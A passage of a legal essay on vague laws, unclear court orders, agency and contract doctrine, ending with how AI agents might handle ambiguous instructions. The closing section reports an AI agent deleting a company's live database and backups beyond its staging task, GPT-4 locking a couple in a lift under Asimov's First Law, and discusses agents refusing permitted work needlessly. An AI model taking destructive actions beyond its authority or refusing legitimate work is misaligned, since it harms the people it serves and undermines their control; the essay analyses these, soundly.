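Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both assumed that the clause would be valid if it concerned actual conduct. They disagreed about what Congress had written and what a court should do if it can't be sure. Kavanaugh would keep an Act of Congress in force whenever a reasonable reading allows it. Gorsuch would not use the presumption that a statute is valid to add years to a prison sentence unless Congress had clearly authorised them.

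Gorsuch has the better argument about the clause's wording, mainly because the Court had read nearly identical words his way in 2004. Kavanaugh is more persuasive about what a sensible legislature would have wanted, and Gorsuch himself said it might have been a good idea for Congress to write the clause Kavanaugh's way.

Thomas and Alito joined the whole dissent. Chief Justice John Roberts joined Kavanaugh on the text but not on avoidance, so only three justices endorsed using avoidance to save the clause.

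### How much of the law falls

The Court voided the residual clause and left the elements clause in force. Each man kept his conviction for using a gun in a robbery but lost the one based on conspiracy, which reduced the mandatory part of his sentence from 35 years to 10. His total sentence wouldn't necessarily fall by as much, because the government had conceded that both men were entitled to a full resentencing, where a judge may increase the sentences for the remaining crimes.

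A court can refuse to apply a law to one defendant, as the Supreme Court did in *Hemani*, or strike it down entirely, as it did in *Davis*. After *Davis*, the clause could no longer be applied even to people whose crimes were plainly violent. One of Kavanaugh's examples was an attempted carjacking in which one attacker hit a thirteen-year-old girl in the mouth with a baseball bat and another fired an AK-47 at her family. An appeals judge had called it "nuts" to debate whether this was a crime of violence.

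On the majority's reading, the clause concerned attempted carjacking in general, so neither the bat nor the rifle was relevant. The Court therefore couldn't keep the clause for that case and drop it only in doubtful ones, because a court can draw that line only if the law makes defendants' own conduct matter.

### Old sentences

Voiding a law for everyone raises the question of what happens to people already in prison under it. The U.S. Supreme Court answered this question for the clause struck down in *Johnson* when it decided *Welch v. United States* (2016).

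Gregory Welch pleaded guilty in 2010 to possessing a gun as a felon and received fifteen years under the Armed Career Criminal Act. The sentence rested on three earlier convictions, one of them for a Florida robbery. The victim said Welch had punched him in the mouth and taken his gold bracelet. The appeals court counted the robbery under the Act's residual clause. Welch's case was long finished when the Court decided *Johnson*, and new constitutional rules about criminal procedure generally don't reopen finished cases.

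Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for seven justices, held that the rule in *Johnson* was substantive. A substantive rule changes which conduct or people the law punishes. A procedural rule changes how a court decides whether somebody is guilty, so a trial under the old procedure may still have reached the right result. Before *Johnson*, a person in Welch's position faced at least fifteen years in prison, and afterwards at most ten. Better procedure could not justify the longer sentence, because no valid law authorised it.

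The government agreed with Welch, so the Court appointed a lawyer to argue the other side. She argued that *Johnson* had not put anyone beyond Congress's power to punish, since Congress could restore the same punishment in clearer words. Kennedy responded by citing a 1995 decision on the gun law later at issue in *Davis*. In it, the Court had held that "use" of a gun meant actively employing it, not merely having it. Prisoners could rely on that decision to challenge old convictions even though Congress could, and later did, amend the law to cover possession.

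The lawyer also accepted that a decision narrowing a vague law reopens the cases of people whose conduct the narrowed law doesn't cover. Kennedy thought it would be arbitrary to help those people but not the ones convicted under a law so vague that the Court had to void it. Justice Thomas dissented, partly because *Johnson* left the government free to punish the same offenders under a clearer law.

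Welch didn't win his release outright, because the government could still argue that his robbery conviction counted under the elements clause. If the court agreed, his fifteen-year sentence would stand.

### Advisory guidelines

The same vague words can survive in a document that only advises judges. A judge classified Travis Beckles, a felon with a sawed-off shotgun, as a career offender under the federal Sentencing Guidelines and sentenced him to thirty years in prison. At the time, the guidelines' definition of a crime of violence included a residual clause identical to the one in *Johnson*.

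In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), Justice Thomas wrote for five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that nobody can challenge the advisory federal sentencing guidelines for vagueness. A statute sets the lowest and highest sentence for a crime. Since 2005 the guidelines have only helped judges choose a sentence within that range, and judges may reject the advice. Thomas reasoned that if Congress can leave the choice entirely to judges, as it did for most of American history, it can also give them unclear advice. An offender couldn't predict the sentence even from perfectly clear guidelines, because the judge might not follow them.

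The guidelines matter more than this reasoning implies, though its logic is hard to fault. Judges must begin with them, and Beckles's recommended range began at thirty years. Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2017) called the wider holding "deeply unsound", but agreed that he should lose because official commentary on the guidelines expressly listed possession of a sawed-off shotgun as a crime of violence.

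The ruling affected many more people than Beckles. *Lessons Learned from Retroactive Resentencing After Johnson and Amendment 782* (Devins, 2018) reports that an estimated 21,184 federal prisoners had career-offender sentences, and that courts had expected many of them to be eligible for resentencing. *Beckles* left open what should happen to people sentenced while the guidelines were still binding, before 2005, and lower courts then disagreed about it.

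### What happened after *Johnson* and *Davis*

A federal prisoner usually challenges a finished case by filing a motion to vacate the sentence. The totals below cover motions on all grounds, not just vagueness, for years ending on 30 September.

| Year | Motions to vacate | Decision that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7,390 | |
| 2015 | 5,520 | *Johnson* |
| 2016 | 24,837 | *Welch* |
| 2017 | 7,205 | *Beckles* |
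| 2020 | 6,834 | First full year after *Davis* |

The federal judiciary's annual report, *U.S. District Courts* (2016), attributes the jump in 2016 to *Welch*. Prisoners had one year from *Johnson* to file, and the Court decided *Welch* only about two months before that deadline. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, counted 13,254 motions in June 2016 and 541 that December (*December 2016 Prisoner Petitions to Vacate Sentences*, 2017). Prisoners who had already filed one motion also needed an appeals court's permission to file another. Devins found that requests for this permission rose from 2,757 to 11,347 in a year.

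Far fewer people got out. Jeff Sessions, then Attorney General, said in *Attorney General Sessions Delivers Remarks Calling for a Legislative Fix* (2018) that *Johnson* had led to the release of more than 1,400 people. The Appeal's *Man Sentenced As ‘Career Criminal’ Gets His First Chance At Freedom* reported that about 5,500 prisoners were serving sentences under the Act. Kenneth Agtuca, who had received life in 1993 for unlawfully possessing a gun, won a ruling that his sentence was unconstitutional.

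Devins interviewed judges, court staff, prosecutors and defence lawyers in six districts and found that prisoners in similar situations got different results, depending partly on where their cases were. Some left prison without the usual preparation because nobody could predict when, or whether, a judge would release them. By contrast, when the Sentencing Commission reduced its recommended sentences for drug crimes in 2014, it delayed the first releases for a year so that courts and prisons could prepare. The reduction shortened about 30,000 sentences by an average of 25 months.

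### Reoffending

Sessions said that about 600 of the 1,400 people released, or 42 per cent, had been arrested again within three years of *Johnson*. He described several crimes, including the murder of two teenagers in Utah. In the Eastern District of Tennessee, the Department of Justice reported that 27 people had left prison and that courts had since revoked or changed the terms of supervision for at least 14 of them.

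These figures need a comparison with people who served their full sentences. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Armed Career Criminals* (2021) provides a rough one. Of the armed career criminals released between 2009 and 2011, before *Johnson*, 59 per cent were rearrested within eight years. Among those rearrested, the median time to a new arrest was 16 months, so about 30 per cent of the whole group had been rearrested by then. A rate of 42 per cent after up to three years is compatible with these numbers. But Sessions also said that a majority of those who had been out for two years had been rearrested, which would be near the highest rate the Commission's figures allow.

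SCOTUSblog reported other doubts about the speech. Sessions didn't break down the new offences by type, and his examples may not have been typical. Amy Baron-Evans, a federal defender, pointed to a Sentencing Commission study of crack-cocaine offenders. It found no difference in reoffending between people released early and similar people who had served full terms, but it didn't cover armed career criminals.

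Equal reoffending rates wouldn't fully answer Sessions either. A person released five years early has five extra years in which to commit a crime outside prison, even if early release doesn't make that person more likely to reoffend in any given year. Voiding the clause therefore almost certainly allowed some crimes that longer imprisonment would have prevented, but the published figures don't show how many. They also don't measure the harm that longer imprisonment did to people who never committed another crime.

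### Kavanaugh's forecast

In *Davis*, Kavanaugh predicted that thousands of people convicted of violent gun crimes would probably leave prison early, and that prisoners would flood the courts with challenges. The filing totals show no such surge. U.S. Courts' *Table C-3. U.S. District Courts* (2020) records 6,834 motions to vacate on all grounds in the year that included the one-year filing deadline after *Davis*, fewer than in 2017 and little more than a quarter of the 2016 total.

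The filing totals leave out some older challenges, because many prisoners had filed after *Johnson* and courts had put cases on hold while the Supreme Court considered the gun law. In *Hopper v. USA* (2020), for example, a court lifted the hold on a 2016 motion in April 2020. The totals also don't show how many prisoners were released. The forecast of thousands of early releases therefore remains unproven, and Gorsuch had given a reason to doubt it. Many of these prisoners also had long sentences for their other crimes, which judges could increase.

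Gorsuch also noted that the dissent's own solution would have unsettled old convictions. Judges had approved those convictions by imagining an ordinary case of the crime, so no jury had found that the defendant's actual conduct created the required risk. In *Screws*, the civil rights case about the sheriff, the officers got a new trial for much the same reason.

### Whether voiding makes legislatures write clearer laws

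The *Davis* majority suggested that Congress could replace the clause by listing the crimes it meant, choosing crimes with a certain minimum penalty, or referring expressly to the facts of the defendant's crime. A 2018 House bill had already proposed wording of the last kind.

The same year, Senators Orrin Hatch and Tom Cotton introduced a bill to replace the clause in *Johnson* with one that counted any crime punishable by ten years or more. This test is clear, but Baron-Evans objected that it would cover many people who normally receive much less than the maximum sentence. Neither bill passed in that Congress. In December 2018, after *Dimaya* had cast doubt on the gun law's residual clause, Congress amended that law but left the clause unchanged. The amendment limited the 25-year minimum for repeat violations to people with an earlier final conviction.

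Congress has sometimes responded faster to narrowing. It amended the money-laundering law after *Santos*, and it extended the gun law to possession after the Court had limited "use". These examples weaken the claim that voiding forces legislators to write clearly while narrowing lets them avoid doing so. Legislators seem to respond when they dislike a result, whichever remedy produced it. After *Johnson* and *Davis*, prosecutors could still charge the underlying crimes, so most of the conduct remained punishable even though the Court had struck down a whole clause.

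The concern about drafters is still real. If courts always find a usable core, legislators can write "honest services" and leave the details to judges, as Congress did for the thirteen years between *Skilling* and *Percoco*. But narrowing lets the public keep a rule in its clear cases, which voiding can't do.

Repeated attempts to save a rule also leave more decisions to reopen if a court eventually voids it. In 2007 the Court had its first chance to void the clause at issue in *Johnson*, but it didn't do so until 2015. Judges kept imposing sentences under the clause in the meantime, including Welch's in 2010, and then had to reopen them.

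## Unclear orders to one person: injunctions, agency and contracts

Someone who can't tell what a statute forbids has nobody to ask, and a court will usually answer only after an arrest. An order from a judge or a client has a particular author and recipient, so the recipient can often ask the author what it means. The laws of injunctions, agency and contracts include many rules on who should clear up the doubt and who bears the loss if nobody does.

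### Injunctions

An injunction is a court order that requires a party to do or stop doing something. A party who disobeys may be in contempt of court and can be fined or jailed. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, therefore requires judges to state an injunction's terms specifically and to describe the acts it restrains or requires "in reasonable detail", without referring to another document for that description.

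A federal judge in Philadelphia ignored this rule in the dispute that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *International Longshoremen's Association, Local 1291 v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967). Longshoremen wanted four hours' pay when bad weather postponed their work until the afternoon, and their employers would pay for only one. In June 1965 an arbitrator sided with the employers. The men stopped work over postponements again in July and September, but their union said these disputes were new because nobody had told the men about the delay by 7:30 a.m., as the contract required. The judge expressed no view on this and ordered the union "to comply with and to abide by" the arbitrator's award.

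The union's lawyer asked what the order meant. The judge replied, "That you will have to determine," and a little later added, "You read the English language and I do." After another strike the following February, he held the union in contempt and fined it $100,000 a day.

The Supreme Court threw out both the order and the fine. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the law forbids punishing anyone for disobeying "a command that defies comprehension". He explained that the award stated what the contract meant but didn't command anything, so nobody could say what obeying it involved. The accusation kept changing even at the contempt hearing. The union's offence might have been the strike, its request for a meeting about the latest dispute, or its officials' failure to tell the men that the strike was unauthorised. The most natural guess was that the order banned strikes, but the employers had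 expressly told the judge that they weren't asking for a ban.

Cancelling an unclear injunction is the counterpart of voiding a vague statute, though judges do it more readily. They have less reason to rescue an injunction, because the judge who wrote it can write a better one within days. The Federal Circuit (2022), for example, could not tell whether one paragraph of an injunction about a competitor's trade secrets stopped the company Topcon from using its own software platform, so it cancelled the paragraph and sent it back to the trial judge for clarification. The Fifth Circuit found a similar fault in an order that a university "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams. The university could hardly abolish the teams under that order, but it was unclear whether it could halve their budgets.

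Other injunctions are clear in most cases but leave borderline ones in doubt. When people complete a bankruptcy, the court grants a discharge, which works as an injunction against collecting their old debts. Mann (2019), in *Justices reject subjective standard on sanctions for violating the bankruptcy discharge*, explains how the Supreme Court dealt with one such borderline case, *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019). After his discharge, Bradley Taggart was still in litigation with a business called Sherwood, and a state court ordered him to pay Sherwood's legal fees. The discharge would normally have covered those fees, but the state court thought Taggart had lost its protection when he "returned to the fray" of litigation. Other courts later decided that the discharge did cover the fees, but by then Sherwood had already tried to collect them.

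Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a creditor is not in civil contempt if there was a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the discharge barred its conduct. He took the phrase from an 1885 decision, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The test is objective, so a sincere but unreasonable belief usually won't protect a creditor. Taggart had wanted a stricter rule, under which creditors would act at their own risk unless they asked the bankruptcy court first. Breyer rejected it because some doubt about a discharge is common, and constant requests for rulings would cause delay and expense. The appeals court then found that Sherwood had a fair ground of doubt, which would have been hard to deny because a state court had agreed with Sherwood.

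*Taggart* resembles lenity because doubt helps the person the court might punish. But a court applying lenity gives the statute a narrower meaning, while nobody narrowed Taggart's discharge, and he still didn't have to pay the fees. The decision is closer to Nam's proposal, in which lenity would excuse a defendant without changing what the law means.

A rule that protects people from unclear orders also gives them a reason not to ask what an order means. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the Trump administration to stop removing a group of Venezuelan migrants from the country. He said at a hearing that planes carrying them should turn back, but his short written order didn't mention planes, and the government handed the passengers over to El Salvador. The appeals judge Gregory Katsas wrote in August 2025 that the "ambiguities" in the order made it impossible to say definitively that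 officials were in contempt, Good Morning America reported. The order could be read as barring either taking the migrants out of US territory, which had already happened, or giving up custody of them.

In April 2026 a divided appeals court ended the contempt investigation. According to PBS's *Appeals court orders judge to end contempt investigation of deportation flights*, Judge Neomi Rao wrote that criminal contempt requires an order that is "clear and specific", and that this one had not clearly barred the transfer. A piece in Just Security argued that the administration had plainly violated the order. The officials could have asked Boasberg what he meant before handing anyone over, but on Rao's reasoning they didn't have to, because a judge can only punish people for disobeying a clear order.

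### When an agent may act on a reasonable mistake

Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as stockbrokers and auctioneers, is stricter with a recipient who doesn't ask for clarification. Computer scientists also use the word "agent", and Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* points out that both fields recognise the problem of under-specified instructions.

Most of the rules come from court decisions, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sums up in its Restatements. Courts often follow a Restatement but don't have to. Open Casebook's *Agency* quotes the current test, from section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. An agent who knows what the principal means by an instruction must follow that meaning. Otherwise, the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given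 the circumstances and the agent's duty of loyalty.

Agents may also do whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands those objectives at the time. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the way but not a games console. A harder example is a photographer's business manager who has permission to deposit cheques from magazines. One cheque says on the back that anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. The manager's job includes endorsing cheques, but the manager doesn't believe it includes giving up the photographer's claims, and so has no authority to give them up.

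Under section 44 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, an agent who reasonably misreads an ambiguous instruction has authority to act on the mistaken reading, provided the ambiguity comes from facts the agent has no notice of. Suppose a client tells a broker to sell "my Acme shares". The broker knows of only one company called Acme and sells those shares, but the client meant shares in a second Acme. The sale was authorised, and the client is bound by it. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) similarly held that a principal's loss from an agent's reasonable reading "cannot be shifted to the agent".

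The principal may also have to keep promises that the agent made to other people. In *The Talge Mahogany Company v. Yeager Manufacturing Company et al* (Stacy, 1932), a mahogany company had told its agent by telegram to sit in on a creditors' meeting and "plug for us". The agent agreed to a compromise over the debt, and the company later said it had never authorised one. The Supreme Court of North Carolina held the company to the compromise because the company's own words supported the agent's reading.

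### When the agent should notice the ambiguity

The rule changes when a careful agent would see that an instruction could mean two things. Under a comment to section 44, an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act on any of them, and must contact the principal for clearer instructions. This applies even if the agent didn't notice the ambiguity. Choosing a reasonable reading doesn't protect the agent either, because the other reading was also reasonable.

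Donnelly (1978) describes *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy*, a case about a stockbroker's mistake. On 19 July 1972 David Leahy told his broker, Leonard Betz, to buy 1,000 shares of Occidental Petroleum. The stock exchange had suspended trading in the shares. Leahy remembered asking Betz to buy "after the market opened and resumed trading", but Betz remembered being told to buy when the market opened.

Betz could have carried out such an instruction in two ways. If he placed the order during the suspension, a specialist at the exchange would match it with other waiting orders, and Leahy would pay a single "pool" price when trading resumed. If he waited until the shares were trading again, Leahy would pay the market price at that moment. Betz placed an order on the 19th and another at 9:18 the next morning. Trading resumed at about 10:30, and the order went through at the pool price of $18.25. By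 the time the firm telephoned Leahy, the shares were selling for $16. Leahy refused to pay. The firm sold the shares on 7 August at $13.25, lost about $5,000, and sued him for that amount.

The Supreme Court of Missouri ruled for Leahy. Betz should have realised that the instruction could mean either thing. He took a risk by acting without calling, so his firm bore the loss. The court was arguably too kind to Betz in calling the instruction ambiguous, since "resumed trading" seems fairly plain. The result would have been the same, because an agent who disobeys a clear instruction also bears the loss.

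Betz had no cautious reading to choose, because neither way of buying was a more limited version of the other. If he had waited and the shares had jumped to $21, Leahy could have complained that Betz had missed the pool price. A telephone call would have settled the matter, and Betz still had more than an hour to make one after he placed the second order.

Courts elsewhere sometimes divide the loss. Alexi's *Is there a duty upon a stockbroker to ensure that the instructions* quotes a British Columbia judge on *Smart v. Fowler*, an earlier case in which the court held that broker and customer each had a duty to be clear, and divided liability between them. Dividing the loss seems fairer when the customer also spoke carelessly. But the broker knows how the exchange handles a suspended stock and the customer may not, which is a good reason to expect the broker to ask what the customer means.

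An instruction can also become ambiguous after the principal gives it. *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (Krucker, 1970) concerned a divorced father, William Gardenhire, who had sold his interest in some land. The buyers paid monthly instalments of $200 or more through an escrow company, which holds money for the parties to a sale. Gardenhire told the company to pass his share of each instalment to his former wife to support their three children, and he could cancel the arrangement on sixty days' notice. The instruction was clear enough until 1963, when the buyers paid the whole balance at once. The company sent the former wife $9,749.31. A year later Gardenhire learned that the children were in foster care and tried to cancel, but the money had gone.

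The Arizona Court of Appeals held that the company should have asked him before paying. Unlike Betz, the company had a cautious option. It could have kept sending her the usual monthly sum and held the rest while it wrote to him. Both readings of his letter allowed that much, and the company could easily have paid the rest a few weeks later.

An agent who decides not to act has to say so quickly. In *Galigher v. Jones* (1889), a customer ordered his broker to sell some stocks and buy others, but the broker disagreed and didn't carry out the order. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the broker had to follow the directions or give notice that he declined to continue as agent. He sent his notice by post, and the Court thought the delay inexcusable because he could have used the telegraph. He had to pay the customer's losses on both sets of stocks.

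Faster communication probably explains part of how these rules developed. Early American cases held that courts should read a merchant's ambiguous orders against the merchant. That makes sense when the agent is across an ocean and a reply takes months, but an agent who can telephone to ask what an order means has less excuse for guessing.

### Emergencies

Section 47 of the *Restatement (Second)* gives an agent extra authority if something unforeseen happens that the instructions don't cover, the agent can't practicably reach the principal, and action seems necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the property or business in the agent's care. Chest of Books' *Extent Of Agent's Authority Part 5* gives the traditional commercial examples. A seller told to hold out for a certain price may take less for perishable goods if waiting would cost the owner more, and a ship's master may sell the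 ship in a great emergency.

Betz couldn't have relied on this exception. Leahy was reachable, and because he didn't yet own the shares, he would have lost only the chance of a better price. The exception also covers only what the agent reasonably thinks necessary. A ship's master who needs money for repairs may have to borrow against the cargo, but has no authority to trade it for profit.

| The agent's situation | Does the agent have authority to act? | Who normally bears the loss? |
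|---|---|---|
| Knows what the principal means | Yes, but only on that meaning | The agent, for departing from it |
| Reasonably misreads the instruction, with no reason to suspect a second meaning | Yes, on the mistaken reading | The principal |
| Should notice a second meaning and can ask | No | The agent, for acting without asking |
| Can't ask, and an unforeseen event threatens a substantial loss | Yes, to do what seems reasonably necessary | The principal |

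### Contracts that don't exist and contracts read against their drafter

A contract is an agreement between two parties, neither of whom can give the other orders. If its words are unclear, a court can't simply ask what one party wanted, as it could with a principal's instructions to an agent, because the other party may have wanted something different.

Courts refuse to enforce some agreements because the terms are too indefinite. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), an architect had promised a draftsman "a fair share of my profits" on top of his salary, and New York's highest court held the promise too vague to enforce. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the terms must give a court a basis for deciding whether someone broke the agreement and what the remedy should be. But judges try hard to interpret an agreement before rejecting it as too vague. Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1921 that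 "indefiniteness must reach the point where construction becomes futile".

*Cohen Grocery* struck down the ban on unreasonable prices that year. Yet modern American sales law lets a court set a reasonable price when two merchants agree on a sale and leave the price open. A judge can apply much the same phrase here because the merchants are disputing how much money one owes the other, while the grocer was facing a criminal charge. The merchants also chose to deal with each other and could have fixed a price themselves.

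Other agreements fail because of a misunderstanding. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), an English merchant agreed to sell 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex *Peerless* from Bombay". Two ships called *Peerless* sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller delivered cotton from the December ship, but the buyers said they had meant the October one and refused to pay. The court ruled for the buyers without giving reasons. Later lawyers have usually explained the result by saying that no contract existed, because the two sides meant different ships.

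Under the modern rule, there is no contract if each party attached a different meaning to an important term and neither had reason to know what the other meant. But if the seller had known that the buyers meant the October ship, and the buyers had not known there was another, the contract would have been for October, so here too the person with reason to notice the problem loses by keeping quiet about it.

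Courts may refuse to enforce an agreement even when one party's reading fits entirely inside the other's. In *Oswald v. Allen* (1969), a Swiss collector offered $50,000 for an American woman's Swiss coins. She kept most of them in a set she called her Swiss collection and a few valuable ones among her rarities. He thought he was buying every Swiss coin, and she thought she was selling only the Swiss collection. Both readings included that collection, but the federal appeals court held that there was no contract. Enforcing the overlap would have made him pay $50,000 for less than he had offered to buy. Narrowing a criminal statute does not create this problem, because it takes nothing from the defendant.

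If the parties clearly made a contract and one of them wrote it, a court can read an ambiguous term against the writer, under a rule called *contra proferentem*. In *Mastrobuono v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1995), a couple had signed a brokerage's standard form, which required any dispute to go to arbitration. The arbitrators awarded them $400,000 in punitive damages. The firm objected that the form chose New York law, which did not let arbitrators award such damages. The form didn't make clear whether it adopted that restriction, and the Supreme Court held that the firm couldn't claim the benefit of the doubt because it had drafted the form.

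This rule is the closest contract law comes to lenity. It is a last resort for a term that ordinary interpretation can't settle, and it reads the term against the side that could have written it more clearly. It doesn't always narrow the term, however. The Mastrobuonos won because the Court chose the reading that gave the arbitrators more power. Against an insurance company, the rule often makes a policy cover more.

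### Escaping blame and having permission

Under some of these rules, doubt about an order is a defence for someone who has already acted, but it doesn't give anyone a new right to act. The Philadelphia union escaped its fine, but Stewart pointed out that the strikes would have broken its contract with the employers even if the judge had issued no order. Sherwood escaped sanctions in *Taggart* but still had no right to the legal fees.

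The agency rules do more, because an agent's authority affects other people. If the agent's reading is reasonable, the agent owes the principal nothing for the mistake and can also commit the principal to a deal, as happened to the mahogany company. An agent who has a duty to ask loses that power. An agent who goes ahead without authority may have to compensate both the principal and the outsider who relied on the deal. The outsider can sometimes still hold the principal to the deal if the principal led the outsider to believe that the agent was authorised.

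Under the rules on indefiniteness and misunderstanding, neither party has to perform and neither can demand performance. The cotton buyers didn't have to pay for the December shipment, but they couldn't have sued for the October one either. Reading a term against its drafter does let the recipient enforce it, but only against the drafter.

None of these rules gives the recipient of an instruction rights over a stranger. Suppose a customer tells a removal firm to collect a piano from "12 Park Road", and the town has two Park Roads. The firm reasonably goes to the only one it knows of and takes a piano that belongs to somebody else. The customer can't blame the firm for misreading the instruction, but the piano's owner can still sue the firm, however reasonable the mistake, because the customer had no power to let anyone take that piano.

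## Whether an AI agent should narrow, ask or decline

Reading a rule narrowly restricts an AI agent if the rule grants permission, but lets it do more if the rule forbids something. For example, an agent whose principal tells it to "tidy up the server" will do less if it reads the instruction narrowly, whereas one told not to touch anything sensitive can do more. An agent that copied lenity mechanically, reading every unclear rule in its own favour, would end up with wide permissions and few limits.

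A penal rule forbids people to do something and authorises officials to punish them for it, so lenity narrows both the prohibition and the power to punish. For example, when Chief Justice Marshall held that a river was not the high seas, he narrowed both the prohibition on sailors and the power of prosecutors. An AI agent with an unclear instruction is in much the same position as the prosecutor, because it is unclear how much power the agent has over somebody else's affairs.

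English judges have expressed the difference as opposite presumptions. *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action?* (Mortimer, 2012) quotes Mr Justice Laws, who said that private persons may do anything the law doesn't prohibit, but that a public body must justify what it does "by positive law". Laws was ruling against a council that had banned deer hunting on its own land because most of its members found hunting immoral. A private landowner could have done the same, but the council's statutory powers didn't let it act for that reason.

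The U.S. Supreme Court takes a similar view of federal agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (edited reprint in Reason's *2022 WV v EPA*, 2022), it said that agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and that Congress rarely grants extraordinary powers in "vague terms".

Some judges don't apply this presumption to every public body. In a 1979 case, Sir Robert Megarry held that the English police could have the Post Office tap a suspect's telephone, because nothing made it unlawful. Mortimer prefers that view for police forces and government departments, whose powers don't come entirely from statute. One argument for it is that the Crown, like a natural person, may make contracts and manage its own affairs. This argument doesn't apply to an AI agent, which manages the principal's affairs.

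### Voiding a grant and voiding a prohibition

An agent that treats a hopelessly vague grant of authority as void has no authority under it. The server stays untidy, and the principal can write a better instruction. Voiding a hopelessly vague prohibition is riskier because it removes a restraint. "Don't do anything inappropriate with customer data" may be no clearer than the ban on annoying passers-by in *Coates*, but an agent that considered it void could publish the data.

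Courts accept the loss of a vague criminal prohibition because enforcing it would punish people without fair warning. An agent isn't punished for holding back from a doubtful act, so the main reason for voiding the prohibition doesn't apply, but voiding it would still remove its protection. The agent should instead avoid whatever any plausible reading of the prohibition covers, or ask what it means.

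*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers could borrow the void-for-vagueness doctrine for the written principles they use to train AI models. One of its examples is a principle that tells a model to choose the "most worthwhile" response. A developer could probably delete that principle without much loss. The paper also quotes a principle that tells models not to support "unethical" behaviour. "Unethical" is just as contestable, but deleting this principle would remove a restraint, so the developer should write a replacement before deleting it.

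A rule worded as a prohibition can require action. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, for example, forbids a robot to let a human come to harm "through inaction", so the robot must act to prevent harm. In a test by He and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 was given this law and control of an imaginary lift. It was told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus and that a couple in the lift insisted on going to the lobby. The model locked them in. An agent should therefore classify a rule by what the rule would have it do, and read a duty to prevent harm as narrowly as any other grant of power.

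Many instructions permit one thing and prohibit another. "Clear some space on the shared drive, but don't delete anything important" might permit deleting only temporary files, or old downloads as well, and "important" might mean only contracts, or photographs too. The agent may safely do what every reading of the permission allows and no reading of the prohibition forbids. Here, that means deleting temporary files that are neither contracts nor photographs.

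### Needless refusals

One objection is that an agent following these rules would refuse too much. Pochampally (2026) writes in *DelegationBench* that "asking about everything defeats the purpose of having an agent." An agent that kept declining would be worse than one that kept asking.

Pochampally also has some evidence that people don't want agents to treat a user's words as the exact limit of what they may do. The sample was very small, with three computer-science students judging whether an agent should take various actions immediately. In twelve pairs of scenarios, the user either requested the action or requested something narrower, such as a review of tomorrow's calendar instead of a change to it. The share of votes for acting fell from 81 to 53 per cent when the user hadn't requested the action, but a majority still favoured acting in eight of the twelve cases.

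Mortimer similarly argues that government could hardly function if officials needed specific authority for everything they did. New Zealand police once collected belongings from a crashed car to keep them safe. No statute specifically authorized this, but few drivers would object.

Part of the answer is that permission to do a job also covers unstated acts that are necessary or incidental to it, as in agency law. Chief Justice Sian Elias of New Zealand, whose strict view Mortimer rejects, made a similar exception for incidental acts. Mortimer replies that nobody can say clearly what counts as incidental. That is true in borderline cases, but an agent with permission to edit a file doesn't need separate permission to open it.

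An agent should also require clearer wording when a mistake could do more harm. The Supreme Court's presumption in *West Virginia* applied only to extraordinary powers. In a smaller example from Pochampally, a user tells an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for thirty days, but permanently deleting it requires more confidence that the user would approve.

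Some needless refusals will remain. The principal finds out about them quickly, because the work hasn't been done and the agent has explained why, whereas an unauthorised deletion may go unnoticed until somebody needs the file. But a refusal still wastes time, so an agent should take that into account and not treat refusing as automatically safe.

### A procedure for unclear instructions

An agent with an unclear instruction can go through these steps:

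1. List the plausible readings, and estimate the chance that the right one isn't on the list.
2. See whether the readings nest, so that one authorises only acts that all the others also authorise.
3. If they don't, look for individual acts that all the readings authorise.
4. Check that doing only the common acts would be harmless and useful.
5. Ask the principal, if an answer can come in time and is worth the interruption.
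6. Otherwise, either do the common acts or decline, whichever has the lower expected cost, and tell the principal which parts of the job remain.

**Listing the readings.** Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, identify three things that an instruction can leave unclear: the action, the object and the environment in which the agent acts. The environment is easy to forget. They describe a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. The instruction didn't confine the agent to that copy, and the agent deleted the company's live database and the backups. Users rarely list which actions are off limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes, so a list of readings is never quite complete.

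The agent may be able to find the missing information in old emails or records, but repeated searching soon stops being worthwhile. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for this. Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

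*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*].

If *p* and *α* are both one half, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. The next search's chance falls to about 17 per cent after one failure and 10 per cent after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

**Finding the common acts.** Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, state a simple version of this step. If an action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, the agent should take it without asking. For example, a group choosing a flat may not have decided whether it cares more about price or location. If the same flat is best either way, the agent needn't ask.

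Li and colleagues' condition is stricter than the one for narrowing, because the chosen flat finishes the job whatever the user prefers. A narrowed instruction usually leaves something undone. For example, every reading of an instruction may permit an agent to delete a few files, but deleting only those files may finish the job under just one reading. Li and colleagues would have the agent ask in that case, and it should if it can.

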